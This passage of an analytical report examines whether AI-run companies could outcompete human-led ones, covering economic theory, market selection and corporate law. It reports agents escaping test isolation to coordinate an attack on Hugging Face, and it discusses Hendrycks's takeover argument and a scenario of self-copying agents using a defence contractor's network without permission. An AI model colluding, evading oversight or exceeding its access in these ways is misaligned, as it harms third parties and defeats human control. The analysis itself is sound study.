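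Agents have also coordinated when nobody wanted them to. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another during a cybersecurity test discovered a shared store of software packages. They used it as a message board, posting some 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues cite this as a failure of coordination, because the agents acted on false beliefs about how the test would be graded instead of doing their tasks. But the agents also organised themselves fairly impressively. The model's single number for coordination combines the ability to work together with the willingness to pursue the company's goals, and the incident suggests that agents can get better at working together without becoming more willing to pursue those goals.

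### Why companies might shrink instead

*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) examines the costs of dealing with other companies. Learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps its promises are mostly office work, which AI agents may be able to do very cheaply. An agent could ask a hundred suppliers for quotes, negotiate with all of them at once and monitor the chosen one for months. By Coase's reasoning, a company would then outsource more of what it now does itself.

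The paper predicts less than its title suggests. In a September 2025 draft, Shahidi and colleagues wrote that there "may" be significant shifts in what companies make and what they buy. In a later version, they wrote that there will be, once agents can do this work cheaply and well. Neither version predicts that companies will become smaller, and the draft sets aside AI's effect on production costs, the subject of *Organizing Intelligence*.

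Cheap agents also create new transaction costs. When job applications take almost no effort to write, employers receive far more of them and have to work harder to find a good candidate. A company that asks for bids and gets 50,000 could have the same problem. Sellers may make their prices harder to compare, and buyers may have to check whether ten suppliers are really one supplier with ten identities. If so, a company could still find it easier to deal with one of its own departments, or another copy of the same AI, than to use the market.

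Klein and Wieczorek make the more definite prediction that work will move to a market of small, specialised AI agents connected by a shared technical standard. A user would state a goal in ordinary language, and a thin layer of software would pass the work to suitable agents and check the results. They call this the "headless firm", because the part customers see is separate from the part that does the work.

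Their argument starts with the number of connections. If a hundred suppliers each need a custom link to all the others, someone has to maintain 4,950 links. If each connects once to a common standard, there are only a hundred links to maintain. Adding another supplier then costs about the same whether the system has ten members or ten thousand.

Someone must still check the work, and the cost of checking decides whether the arrangement is cheaper. Some checks are reusable, such as a test that every invoice adds up, and their cost rises slowly as more suppliers join a task. Others test whether the suppliers' work fits together, and their number rises with the square of the number of suppliers, so going from ten suppliers to twenty roughly quadruples it. Klein and Wieczorek therefore expect the headless firm to work for research or customer outreach, where mistakes are easy to spot and undo,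 but not for a bank's central ledger or a safety-critical control system.

AI could help large companies. In a 1967 model by the economist Oliver Williamson, each layer of management passes on only part of what the people at the top intended. If 90% gets through each layer, 59% is left after five layers. If AI raised this to 99% per layer, 95% would be left, and a company could work with many more layers.

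They think which effect is stronger depends on how quickly knowledge goes out of date. In law, medicine and software, a company has to keep updating its internal systems. A specialist that sells legal research to hundreds of clients can spread the cost of following every new ruling, while a company that does its own research has to pay all of it. They expect companies in these fields to break up, and companies in logistics, manufacturing and routine transactions to grow.

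This argument is weaker against an AI-run company than against a human one. A giant company with millions of customers can spread the cost of following new rulings as well as a specialist can, and it can update every copy at once. Klein and Wieczorek reply that large systems are slower to change because they need central planning and repeated testing first. They haven't tested their prediction against data on company sizes, and they assume rather than show that the cost of reusable checks rises slowly. They also founded a company that builds infrastructure for this kind of business.

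Companies also keep some work in-house to protect trade secrets from suppliers. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that very capable AI might be able to work out a competitor's methods anyway, which would weaken this reason to avoid outsourcing. They treat it as an open question what companies will do themselves and what they will outsource.

Startups built around AI have so far employed about 25% fewer people than others founded at the same time, and have had fewer layers of management, according to research cited by Imas and colleagues. Both theories can explain why they are smaller. *Organizing Intelligence* argues that AI that is competent but poor at coordinating leads to small companies, which would become large only after coordination improved. *The Headless Firm* argues that companies stay small because they can buy so much from others.

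The startup figures also count only people. A company with 20 employees and 2,000 agents is small if only its employees are counted and large if its agents are included, so Imas and colleagues want statisticians to record how much AI a company rents as well as how many people it employs. AI even makes it hard to say where a company ends, because the same model can do the same task in the same way as the company's own agent or as a supplier's. The two arrangements differ in who gives the model instructions, who keeps what it learns and who pays when it makes a mistake.

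The two predictions may also be compatible. Klein and Wieczorek expect a few enormous companies to run the software that connects everyone, with a huge number of tiny specialists around them and little in between. They warn that a connecting company would become a gatekeeper if it also decided which specialists get work, how they rank and what they may charge. The specialists would then be legally separate companies, but would depend on it almost as much as its own departments do.

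Workers' jobs wouldn't necessarily be safer if AI-run companies were small. A human-led retailer might buy its bookkeeping from one AI-run supplier, its advertising from another and its customer service from a third. A few people would lose their jobs each time, and the retailer could survive with human managers and hardly any other staff.

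## Whether market competition selects the most automated company

A retailer like that would keep its managers only as long as its customers and investors stayed with it. Premise 3 of the argument is that both would leave once an AI-run rival was cheaper or better. Economists call this market selection. Companies that perform better gain customers and capital, and the others shrink or close. But plenty of badly run companies have stayed in business for decades.

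### What selection needs

Market selection can change an industry only if companies differ, their differences last or spread by copying, and those differences affect how fast the companies grow. If every insurer changed its methods at random each January, the insurers with the best methods would gain customers for a year and then lose those methods.

*Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) gives the classic account of how market competition selects companies without anyone planning it. In its example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Before long, only the travellers on that road are still moving. In the same way, companies that make a profit survive, whatever the reason. They don't have to be as efficient as possible, only better than their actual competitors.

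One of Alchian's examples resembles the argument about AI. Suppose wages rise, and every employer tells a researcher that it hasn't changed its workforce. Companies that already use more machinery and less labour now have lower costs than the rest, so more of them survive. The average company then ends up with fewer workers per machine, even if no manager decides to automate.

In Alchian's theory, imitation takes the place of heredity. Companies copy whatever seems to have made others successful, and sometimes they copy it badly and improve it by accident. Nelson and Winter (1982), in *An evolutionary theory of economic change*, built a fuller theory around routines, a company's habitual ways of doing things. Routines depend largely on knowledge that nobody has written down, so they tend to last but are hard to copy exactly.

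The economist Edith Penrose objected in 1952 that such comparisons with biology leave out human intentions. As Levallois recounts in *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?*, she also thought they made the growth of companies look natural and even inevitable, and drew attention away from public policy. Her objection applies to AI-run companies too. The owners of a human-led insurer can anticipate an AI-run rival and buy it, copy its software or lobby against it. Penrose became much less critical of evolutionary economics later in life, but one can accept the theory and still recognize that people can respond to competition before it ruins them.

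### How long a takeover could take

The simplest model of market selection is the replicator equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. Let *s* be the share of a market that AI-run companies hold, and *g* the difference between their growth rate and that of human-led companies:

ds/dt = g·s(1 − s)

The market share of AI-run companies rises slowly at first because there are few of them. It rises fastest at 50%, then slows as human-led companies have fewer customers left to lose.

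The ratio of AI-run to human-led sales, s/(1 − s), grows at the constant rate *g*. It is 1 to 99 when AI-run companies have 1% of the market, and 1 to 1 when they have 50%. To go from 1% to 50%, the ratio has to grow 99-fold, which takes ln(99)/*g*, or about 4.6/*g*, years.

| Growth advantage per year (*g*) | From 1% to 10% | From 1% to 50% | From 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 120 years | 230 years | 460 years |
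| 0.1 | 24 years | 46 years | 92 years |
| 0.5 | 5 years | 9 years | 18 years |

At 0.1, AI-run companies grow about ten percentage points a year faster than their rivals. Most investors would consider that excellent, but the companies would still need a working lifetime to reach half the market. At 0.5, they might have 1% of the market when a government is elected and a majority two elections later.

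In late 2026, fully AI-run companies had far less than 1% of any large market. If they have a steady growth advantage, going from 0.01% to 1% takes them as long as going from 1% to 50%, because the ratio of their market share to that of all other companies grows about a hundredfold in each case. For about half the time it takes to grow from 0.01% to 50%, they could therefore be too small for anyone to notice in economic statistics.

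Lower costs help a company grow faster than its rivals only if it uses them to undercut those rivals or to expand. Suppose AI-run companies earn 20% a year on their capital, human-led ones earn 10%, and both reinvest everything. Then *g*, the difference in their growth rates, is roughly 0.1. If the owners of both take out half of the profits, *g* falls to about 0.05, and the 46 years become 92. Outside investment in the AI-run companies could shorten this a great deal.

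Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, studied a model in which companies can grow only by reinvesting profits. They proved that a company with consistently higher returns drives out a less profitable one if their owners are equally patient. If they aren't, survival depends on the return multiplied by the owner's discount factor, which measures how much the owner values money next year compared with money now. An AI-run company that turns each dollar into $1.20, and whose owner has a discount factor of 0.80, has a product of 0.96. A human-led company that turns each dollar into $1.10, with a more patient owner at 0.90, has a product of 0.99. If these figures stayed the same, the human-led company would eventually take the market despite being less efficient.

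Adding investors made market selection less reliable. In some of Blume and Easley's examples, investors with mistaken beliefs grow richer and keep inefficient companies alive by funding them. This could protect human-led companies with loyal shareholders, but it could also protect unprofitable AI-run companies while investors are enthusiastic about AI.

The equation also treats *g* as fixed. Nelson and Winter warned that the most profitable way to run a company can change with market conditions, including conditions the winners create. For example, if thousands of AI-run companies expanded at once, they might push up the price of computing power and lose some of their advantage.

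### Why human companies can't copy themselves

In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen asks why the best companies don't clone themselves and take over every industry. Companies differ, and some fail while others grow, but Branwen argues that they can't replicate. A bacterium's copy is hard to tell from the original, but a successful company has to staff a new division with different people, and the division may have nothing of what made the parent good. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the same point in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, arguing that much of a company's character comes from its senior people, who can't be copied.

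Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company is 20% more efficient than its industry's average and each new branch inherits a tenth of its parent's advantage. The first branch would be 2% more efficient than average, and a branch of that branch would be 0.2% more efficient. If branches inherited the full advantage, all of them would be 20% more efficient, and each new branch could build on any improvement in the one before it.

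Human companies also learn slowly from the market. Branwen imagines a business whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. The owner makes millions of decisions and receives a single yes or no about all of them. After a bankruptcy, the owner can't tell whether the mistake was, for example, hiring the wrong accountant or choosing the wrong city. Selection can still find good methods if many companies try different things, but only if the survivors pass on what they did.

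*What fully automated firms will look like* calls the ability to evolve the most profound difference between AI-run and human companies, because an AI-run company could pass on its models, instructions and records intact.

Branwen gives no data on how poorly human companies copy themselves, and some do it well. Fast-food chains open thousands of nearly identical restaurants by writing down how to run one. The economists Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan found that almost all productivity growth in American retail in the 1990s came from better new shops replacing worse ones that closed, and that national chains opened many of the best new shops. This supports the idea behind Branwen's argument, since the companies that could copy themselves did take over, although they took decades to do it and employed millions of people.

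An AI-run company also can't copy some things, such as its customers. A hundred clones of a successful online florist would start with none and would mostly compete with one another.

An AI-run florist would not outgrow its rivals if its success came from an AI model that human-led florists could also rent. Competition would select fully AI-run companies only if they had an advantage that human-led companies couldn't copy without giving up their human managers, such as making decisions faster than any person can approve them.

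### Hendrycks on which AI systems would spread

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies the same theory to AI agents. Market competition then affects what kind of AI runs the winning companies, as well as how much of the work it does. The argument has six steps:

1. There will be many AI agents, with different goals and abilities.
2. New agents will resemble earlier ones, because developers copy and adapt what exists.
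3. Some kinds of agent will spread more than others.
4. Competition between companies and between countries will be strong enough to outweigh efforts to keep AI safe.
5. Selection will favour selfish agents, meaning agents that behave in ways that spread their own kind at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to.
6. Once selfish agents are more capable than people, people may lose control of the future.

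The first three steps, which are the conditions for natural selection, are fairly easy to accept. AI agents already differ, developers build new ones from old ones, and some sell better than others. Hendrycks supports the fourth step with a story about ordinary business decisions. A company checks its AI's work carefully at first. After months without a serious mistake, it drops the checks to save money. Later it gives the AI vaguer tasks, access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. In the story, companies that are slower to hand over this control fall behind their competitors.

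For the fifth step, Hendrycks compares an agent that must never break the law with one that must never get caught breaking it. The second can do everything the first can, and it can also break the law when it won't get caught. It is therefore likely to earn more, and more companies are likely to copy it.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets the three conditions but point out that dog breeding does too. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet many breeds became gentle and obedient because people decided which dogs could breed. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection in the wild. Developers still decide which AI systems to release, and they have reason to withdraw one that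 deceives its users.

They don't claim that a domesticated AI is safe. An army could breed AI systems for killing, just as some people breed dogs for fighting. They also agree with Hendrycks about one case: if AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for money and computing power, the selfish ones would probably win.

Boudry and Friederich respond to the fourth step with two dangerous technologies that became safer while companies and countries competed over them. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and the security failures behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power now causes very few deaths per unit of energy.

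The comparison with airlines is weak, though, because airline customers risk dying in a crash and so have every reason to choose a safe airline. When a company's AI lies to suppliers or hides pollution, the company's customers may only notice the lower price. Competition would then reward the misconduct unless regulators or courts made it expensive. Boudry and Friederich do count regulation and liability among the pressures that made these industries safer. They admit that AI may be harder to regulate than a reactor, because it can go wrong in more ways and engineers understand less of what happens inside it.

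A commenter on *AI and Evolution*, a forum summary of the paper, questioned the fifth step, arguing that behaviour favoured by evolution can come from real concern for someone else. A parent's love for a child, for example, also helps spread the parent's genes. AIs that cared about people might spread best because people would shut down the ones that didn't. The commenter added that AI agents may be able to read one another's code, which would let honest agents find each other and refuse to deal with cheats.

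There is little evidence on this step, and not all of it supports Hendrycks. The highest-scoring model in Andon Labs' vending simulation, GPT-6 Astra, never lied.

Boudry still defended the objection three years after Hendrycks's paper, in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026). Instrumental convergence, the argument that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off, is a separate reason to expect power-seeking AI. Boudry thinks this argument also depends on contested assumptions, but the objection based on dog breeding doesn't answer it.

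That objection is also mostly about selfish AI, and AI-run companies could win markets with perfectly obedient AI. The forum summary compares a business that keeps using people to a clothing company that insists on manual looms. The comparison is fair for replacing workers, but the companies that bought industrial looms kept their human managers, so it is little evidence that competition would remove managers too.

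### How strongly markets select today

Companies in the same industry differ widely in productivity, which they wouldn't if markets quickly weeded out inefficient ones. The economist Chad Syverson estimated in 2004 that, in a typical American manufacturing industry, a factory more productive than 90% of the others makes almost twice as much from the same labour, machinery and materials as one more productive than only 10%. Because this comparison leaves out the top and bottom tenths, the gap doesn't come from a few extreme cases.

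Less productive companies can survive for many reasons. A concrete plant may have no competitor within an hour's drive, and a business may stay with its accountant because switching is a nuisance. An AI-run company would face the same obstacles to winning those customers. A cost advantage of 10% or 20% is much smaller than gaps that have lasted for years without the better company taking over. But retail shows that a better kind of company can replace a worse one when it can open new branches easily, and AI-run companies might be unusually good at that.

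Some companies built around AI have grown very fast with few employees. Lovable, a Swedish company whose software builds apps from written instructions, announced in July 2025 that it had reached $100 million in annualised revenue eight months after launch. It had 45 employees, which works out to about $2.2 million per employee. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, passed $1 billion in annualised revenue that November with a little over 300 employees, or about $3 million per employee. Polsia's reported $4.5 million with one employee is more per employee but far less in total.

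These figures show that a few people can now run a business that once needed hundreds. They are weaker evidence that competition selects the most automated companies. All three companies sell AI products, and demand for those was rising so fast that a less automated company might also have grown quickly. Revenue per employee also leaves out what a company pays for AI. If a company has revenue of $3 million per employee and pays $2 million of it to the supplier of its models, it has $1 million per employee left to cover its other costs and profit.

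The most famous startups are also the luckiest, so their success alone can't show whether automation helps companies compete. Alchian illustrated the role of luck with an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and someone who saw only those pairs might mistake the leaders' luck for skill. A fairer test would compare the growth of every AI-heavy company founded in a given year, including those that closed, with that of human-led companies selling the same thing.

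Imas and colleagues saw no big change in employment or market structure in the economy as a whole by late 2026. The replicator equation predicts this for the early years of a takeover, but we would also see it if no takeover were coming.

### Electronic trading, where people were too slow

Financial trading is the best example of competition almost completely removing people from an activity. In early 1997, most trading in German government bond futures, which are contracts to buy or sell the bonds later at an agreed price, took place in London, where traders stood on an exchange floor and shouted their orders. By the end of 1998, nearly all of it had moved to an electronic exchange in Frankfurt. In the replicator equation, *g* was well above 1.

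Traders left the London floor so fast partly because they want to be where other traders are, so each departure made the floor less useful to those who stayed. Most businesses don't work this way. A bakery's bread, for example, is just as good after some of its customers leave.

People still made the decisions on the electronic exchange, working at screens, until faster software replaced many of them too. Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim studied brief price differences between two American investments that track the same share index, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. A trader can profit by buying the cheaper one and selling the more expensive one. These opportunities typically lasted 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 and only 7 thousandths by 2011, both too short for a person to react. The profit from each opportunity hardly changed, so companies had to keep buying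 faster equipment to avoid falling behind.

This is strong evidence that competition can force people out of a task when speed decides who wins. But the bond futures market made this easier, because every future of a given type is identical, the better price wins at once, and a successful trader can put profits into more trades the same day. None of these conditions holds to the same degree for an insurer or a hospital. Even in trading, people still run the companies, as they do at XTX Markets.

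### Customers, data and brands

In some markets, customers value having a person do the work. Computers have played chess better than any human since the late 1990s, but spectators still follow human champions. The same may be true of some therapists, teachers and musicians. If AI cuts the cost of a service by 20%, but customers will pay 30% more for a person, the human-led company has the advantage, and *g* is negative.

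Customers' preference for dealing with people mainly protects workers who meet customers. A restaurant's guests may want a human waiter but not care who orders the vegetables or sets the prices. Restaurants with human waiters and AI managers could then outcompete restaurants with no human workers.

Established companies can also have data that no rival can copy. *What fully automated firms will look like* gives the example of General Motors, which could hire Tesla's engineers, or run AI engineers just as good, but would still lack the records of millions of hours of driving that Tesla used to train its self-driving software. According to the essay, such data and other intellectual property are likely to become a company's main protection once skilled labour is easy to copy.

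*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that AI agents could either strengthen the largest companies or help small ones. A large company can use its data to improve its agents, which can attract more customers and generate more data. It can also afford to run more agents. But if good agents become cheap and widely available, a startup could do work that used to require a large staff. Neither outcome requires a fully AI-run company. An established insurer with excellent data and human directors might beat every newcomer, including those run by AI.

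Protection from competition doesn't always last. One of Hendrycks's examples is Internet Explorer, which Microsoft made hard to remove from its computers and necessary for certain websites. Users left anyway because other browsers were faster and safer, and Microsoft issued the final version in 2022. Microsoft stayed in business and replaced it with Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. A human-led company could respond to AI-run rivals in the same way, by copying what makes them successful.

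Licences and other legal barriers protect some companies as well, for as long as governments keep them.

### When mixed companies win

The replicator equation above compares only two kinds of company. With three, one kind can gain market share at first and lose it later. Suppose old-style companies that barely use AI start with 98% of a market. Fully AI-run companies and mixed companies, which keep people wherever they still help, start with 1% each. Compared with the old-style companies, AI-run companies grow faster by 0.2 a year and mixed companies by 0.3.

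| Year | Old-style | Fully AI-run | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 78% | 6% | 16% |
| 18 | 28% | 10% | 62% |
| 30 | 1% | 5% | 94% |
| 40 | Under 1% | 2% | 98% |

The share of AI-run companies rises for the first 18 years because they take customers from worse companies. After that, most of their competitors are mixed companies, which are better than AI-run companies, so the AI-run share falls. Someone who saw in year 10 that AI-run companies had grown sixfold might well predict that they would take over.

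The order could also reverse if AI improved until people only slowed a company down. AI-run companies would then grow faster, and mixed ones would start to shrink. Mixed companies could respond by dismissing their remaining workers, so the industry might become fully AI-run without many companies closing. For those workers, the outcome would be similar to losing their jobs because a company closed.

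### Whether AI suppliers would keep the gains

The price an AI-run company pays its AI supplier affects how fast it can grow. Suppose a human-led company makes a product for $100, and an AI-run company can make it for $60 plus whatever it pays for AI. If only one supplier has an AI good enough to do this, it can charge almost $40. The supplier then keeps nearly all of the gain, and the AI-run company's costs are barely lower than its human-led rival's, which gives it little advantage in growing.

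Now suppose several suppliers offer equally good AI, and the computing costs them $5 per product. Competition should push their fee down towards $5. The AI-run company can then make the product for about $65 and undercut the human-led one by a wide margin. If many AI-run companies do this, they will also undercut one another, and most of the gain will go to customers. So AI-run companies would spread fastest when AI suppliers have little power over prices, though the owners of the AI-run companies might not get very rich.

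Competition between suppliers could weaken for several reasons. Sharp and colleagues note that only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced models, and that suppliers usually charge more for more capable ones. Some developers release models that anyone can download and run, which limits what other developers can charge, but a company that uses one still needs computing power and skilled engineers. Cloud providers, software platforms and banks can also act as gatekeepers, because an agent that can't reach a company's data or make a payment is of little use.

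A supplier might also stop renting out its best AI and use it to run businesses of its own. *What fully automated firms will look like* asks why such a company would pay anyone else for work if it could copy an AI worker instead, and whether it would take over the whole economy. The essay's answer draws on Branwen, who sees the market as a slow but unbiased check on planning inside companies. A florist that misjudges its customers learns of the mistake by losing money, but a conglomerate that grew and delivered its own flowers, and paid for this with profits from insurance, could go on misjudging them for years.

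## Whether the law allows a company without people

An AI-run florist can't compete for customers unless the law lets it rent a shop, buy flowers and hold money. Premise 4 of the argument is that the law will allow this in enough places to matter.

The law treats a company as a kind of person. It can own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name, and it remains the same company even if every shareholder and employee leaves. An AI system has none of these powers. A company can't decide or sign anything by itself, though, so people normally direct it and can be held responsible for what it does. If the florist's van hits a cyclist, the cyclist can sue the company, and sometimes also the driver or a careless manager. The shareholders usually lose no more than they invested, a protection called limited liability.

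An AI that controlled a company could use most of the powers of a legal person without being one. Premise 4 therefore depends mainly on who may control a company.

### Where directors have to be human

The US state of Delaware, the legal home of more than two million companies, requires every director of a corporation to be human. In the United Kingdom, the Companies Act 2006 requires at least one human director, and the others can be companies. In Germany, every managing director of a GmbH, the usual form for a private company, must be human.

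American states also offer the limited liability company, or LLC, which needs no board. Its owners, called members, adopt a private contract called an operating agreement, which can give control to almost anyone, including another company.

The rules on human directors restrict who can hold the post much more than they restrict what a director can delegate. A British company could have one director, who approves the AI's annual plan and leaves everything else to it. It would meet the requirement for a human director and still be fully AI-run, because its only human would be on the board. Directors have a legal duty of care, but courts usually examine whether they met it only after something has gone wrong.

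An AI can already do a lot if a person signs for it. For example, Andon Labs signed the lease for the San Francisco shop that its agent Luna manages. Government Technology reported that Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, thought an AI agent could raise money or even buy companies. But it probably couldn't set up an LLC, because Delaware's rules contain "human touches".

It is less clear when a contract made by an AI binds the company. Most American states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which was written when ordering software followed simple rules. Scholz (2018) argues that the Act's wording could make any contract formed by an algorithm valid merely because it is electronic, and that this would create opportunities for fraud. On that reading, a wholesaler that sells 3,000 rubber gloves to a company's AI agent can demand payment even if nobody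 at the company knew about the order.

### An LLC with nobody in it

Most lawyers would say that a robot can't buy a house. The law professor Shawn Bayern thinks they are wrong for practical purposes, as Bayern (2019), in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, explains. The idea first appeared in Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

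1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC does whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The founder transfers the software, and any equipment it runs on, to the LLC.
4. The founder leaves, so the LLC has no members.

The LLC can still own property and make contracts, and the operating agreement still gives legal effect to the software's decisions. The software doesn't have to be intelligent; it could be a simple program that resells online storage. The LLC would need a lawyer, because a company that ignores a lawsuit loses by default, but the founder could hire one in advance.

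The main dispute is about the fourth step. Matt Scherer, who has written several replies to Bayern, argues that courts would not let an LLC continue without members. New York's statute, for example, defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons". Scherer also thinks courts would reject an LLC with no members as absurd, because the law exists to govern human affairs.

Bayern replies that a definition can't override a statute's detailed rules, and that New York's own rules let an LLC survive for a time after its last member leaves. Virginia allows people to form an LLC with no members and sets no default time limit for adding one. A model statute that several states have followed dissolves an LLC after 90 days without members, but in Bayern's reading the operating agreement can change this. A dissolved company continues to exist while it sells its assets and pays its debts, which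 can take years, and software could manage that too.

The purpose of these rules was to let lawyers register "shelf" companies in advance and add members when a client needs a company. A court could decide that they permit nothing more, but Bayern is right that they make it hard to call a memberless LLC unthinkable.

To answer the charge of absurdity, Bayern imagines a robot whose LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later the house is worth $390,000, and the neighbours find out who owns it. They or the seller object to dealing with a robot, and sue. But the seller has been paid, and it isn't clear what wrong anyone has suffered or who should get the house. The example is persuasive partly because nobody has lost anything. If the LLC had cheated its customers, a court would have a much stronger reason to look for a person behind it. Bayern answers that the law should then deal with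 the fraud, as it does when human-led companies commit it.

Two variations avoid the fourth step's main problem. A founder can set up two LLCs, make each the sole member of the other, and then leave both. Or the founder can pay 1,000 strangers a small sum to become members, require 990 of them to agree to any change, and pay 20 to promise to vote no, so that the members can't overrule the software.

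One willing state might be enough, because other American states generally let the state of registration decide how a company governs itself. Shawn Bayern says regulators would find it very hard to prevent such companies because there are so many jurisdictions (*A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations*, Cambridge Blog, 2021). Bayern, Burri and colleagues, in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, look for similar structures in German, Swiss and British law. But a German limited company (GmbH) without human owners would still need a human managing director.

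Even if Bayern is right that people can create such a company, a state could still regulate it, sue it or ask a court to dissolve it. A legislature could also repeal the rules that allowed it.

### Whether jurisdictions compete to admit AI-run companies

The law professor Lynn LoPucki found Bayern's idea alarming. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) predicts that companies with no human controllers would do best at first in crime and terrorism, where they have the greatest advantage over companies run by people. A program can't go to prison, for example. A company would also give the program a legal identity, so it could trade and build up wealth without revealing that it was a program.

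LoPucki doubts that any one government could stop companies without people. Founders can choose where to register a company and can move it later. If one state bans these companies, another can gain business and collect fees by registering them, while much of the harm may happen elsewhere.

Delaware is a good test because taxes and fees on companies bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue. State Senator Stephanie Hansen said in a statement published by Delaware News (2025) that testing AI agents in corporate governance would put Delaware "ahead of other states". In April 2026, the billionaire Mark Cuban posted that a state should let anyone form a company using an AI agent and a digital currency. Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, replied, "On it!" According to Spotlight Delaware, Patibanda-Sanchez said in June that a new type of company would greatly benefit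 the state's revenues.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, add that AI-run businesses will move offshore if the United States doesn't accommodate them. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that both have a conflict of interest, since Patibanda-Sanchez would run the programme and Nay founded Norm Ai, which leads the public-private partnership developing it.

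So Delaware has the motives LoPucki described, but its draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), is stricter than LoPucki's argument might suggest. It would create an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, managed by an AI agent. An AIC would need exactly one member and would dissolve if it had none, which rules out Bayern's fourth step. The agent would have to record everything it does, and the law would presume that it intended the foreseeable results of its actions.

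At first, AICs could exist only in a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial lasting 30 months. A committee that includes the Attorney General and the Chief Justice would choose the participants. Participants would have to tell trading partners that the company was a test and show that they could switch the agent off. Officials could suspend an AIC or ask a court to dissolve it. The committee could exempt participants from some Delaware rules, but not from criminal or consumer protection law. AICs couldn't be banks. Legislators don't expect to consider the bill until 2027.

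The most disputed part is the protection for owners. A member who keeps a minimum amount of cash in the AIC is generally not liable for what it does. Exceptions include using it for fraud and letting it do business that the member should have known was outside its stated purpose. If the minimum were $100,000 and an uninsured AIC with no other assets caused $5 million of damage, its victims might recover only 2% of their losses if no exception applied. The lawyer John Jenkins (2026) asks why anyone would want to protect the owners of such companies at all. He also reports that Ann Lipton, another writer on business law, doubts the protection would work as intended.

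Other jurisdictions have also kept a place for people, at least on paper.

| Jurisdiction | What it has done | People who remain |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming and Tennessee | Recognised decentralised autonomous organisations in law | Members, who usually vote |
| Marshall Islands | Recognised these organisations in 2022 | Members, who usually vote |
| Argentina | Drafted a law on AI-run companies in 2026 | A legal representative and a promoter with unlimited liability |
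| Delaware | Drafted the AIC bill in 2026 | One owner, which can be a company with a human representative |

The Institute for Autonomous Companies' *Legal Personhood for Autonomous Entities* concludes that no existing law on decentralised organisations covers one without human members. So although jurisdictions are competing to register AI-run companies, as LoPucki expected, they aren't yet competing to allow companies without any people. However, if Bayern is right, a state doesn't need a new law to allow them, because its current LLC statute already does.

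### Laws on AI personhood and liability

Several American states have moved in the other direction. Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. These laws would stop a court from treating an AI system as a person, but it is much less clear that they affect an LLC controlled by AI, because the LLC, not the AI, is then the legal person. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would address this more directly by barring AI systems from owning property and from serving as directors, officers or managers of companies.

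Some laws reserve particular jobs for people. In April 2026, Delaware's governor signed a law that bars AI agents from being licensed as nurses or physicians, according to BillSponsor's *Delaware House Bill 191* (2026). If the AIC bill passes, an AI could manage a clinic in Delaware, but the clinic's doctors would still have to be human.

When an AI agent causes harm, liability generally falls on a person or company. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about fares. It rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In California, a law in force since January 2026 bars developers and users of AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A European directive, which member states must put into national law by December 9, 2026, treats software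 as a product, so people injured by defective AI can claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence.

These rules are more useful when victims can find out whose AI harmed them. That was easy with Air Canada's chatbot, but it could be very hard with thousands of agents that copy themselves and then disappear.

### A register of AI-run companies

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, describe a case of this kind, set in 2030. Someone asks an AI assistant to speed up a home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult AI systems from several other companies. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the AI systems involved no longer exist, and nobody admits to owning the one that approved the connection.

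Arbel and colleagues think the law needs to solve two problems. The first, which they call "thin" identity, is to connect each action to a person who may be responsible. The second, "thick" identity, is to work out which AI systems share a goal, so that a penalty affects the ones that did the harm. They illustrate the second problem with twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty commits crimes but the courts always punish Anna, the punishment won't change what Betty does unless she cares about Anna.

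Their solution is the "A-corp", short for algorithmic corporation, which AI systems run and people own. A public register would list each A-corp's human owners and its public keys, the codes that let others check its digital signature. The AI in charge would hold a private key for signing and could give other agents limited permissions, such as letting one copy read emails and another spend up to $100. A seller's software could check the signature and the spending limit in well under a second. An action without a valid signature wouldn't legally count as the A-corp's.

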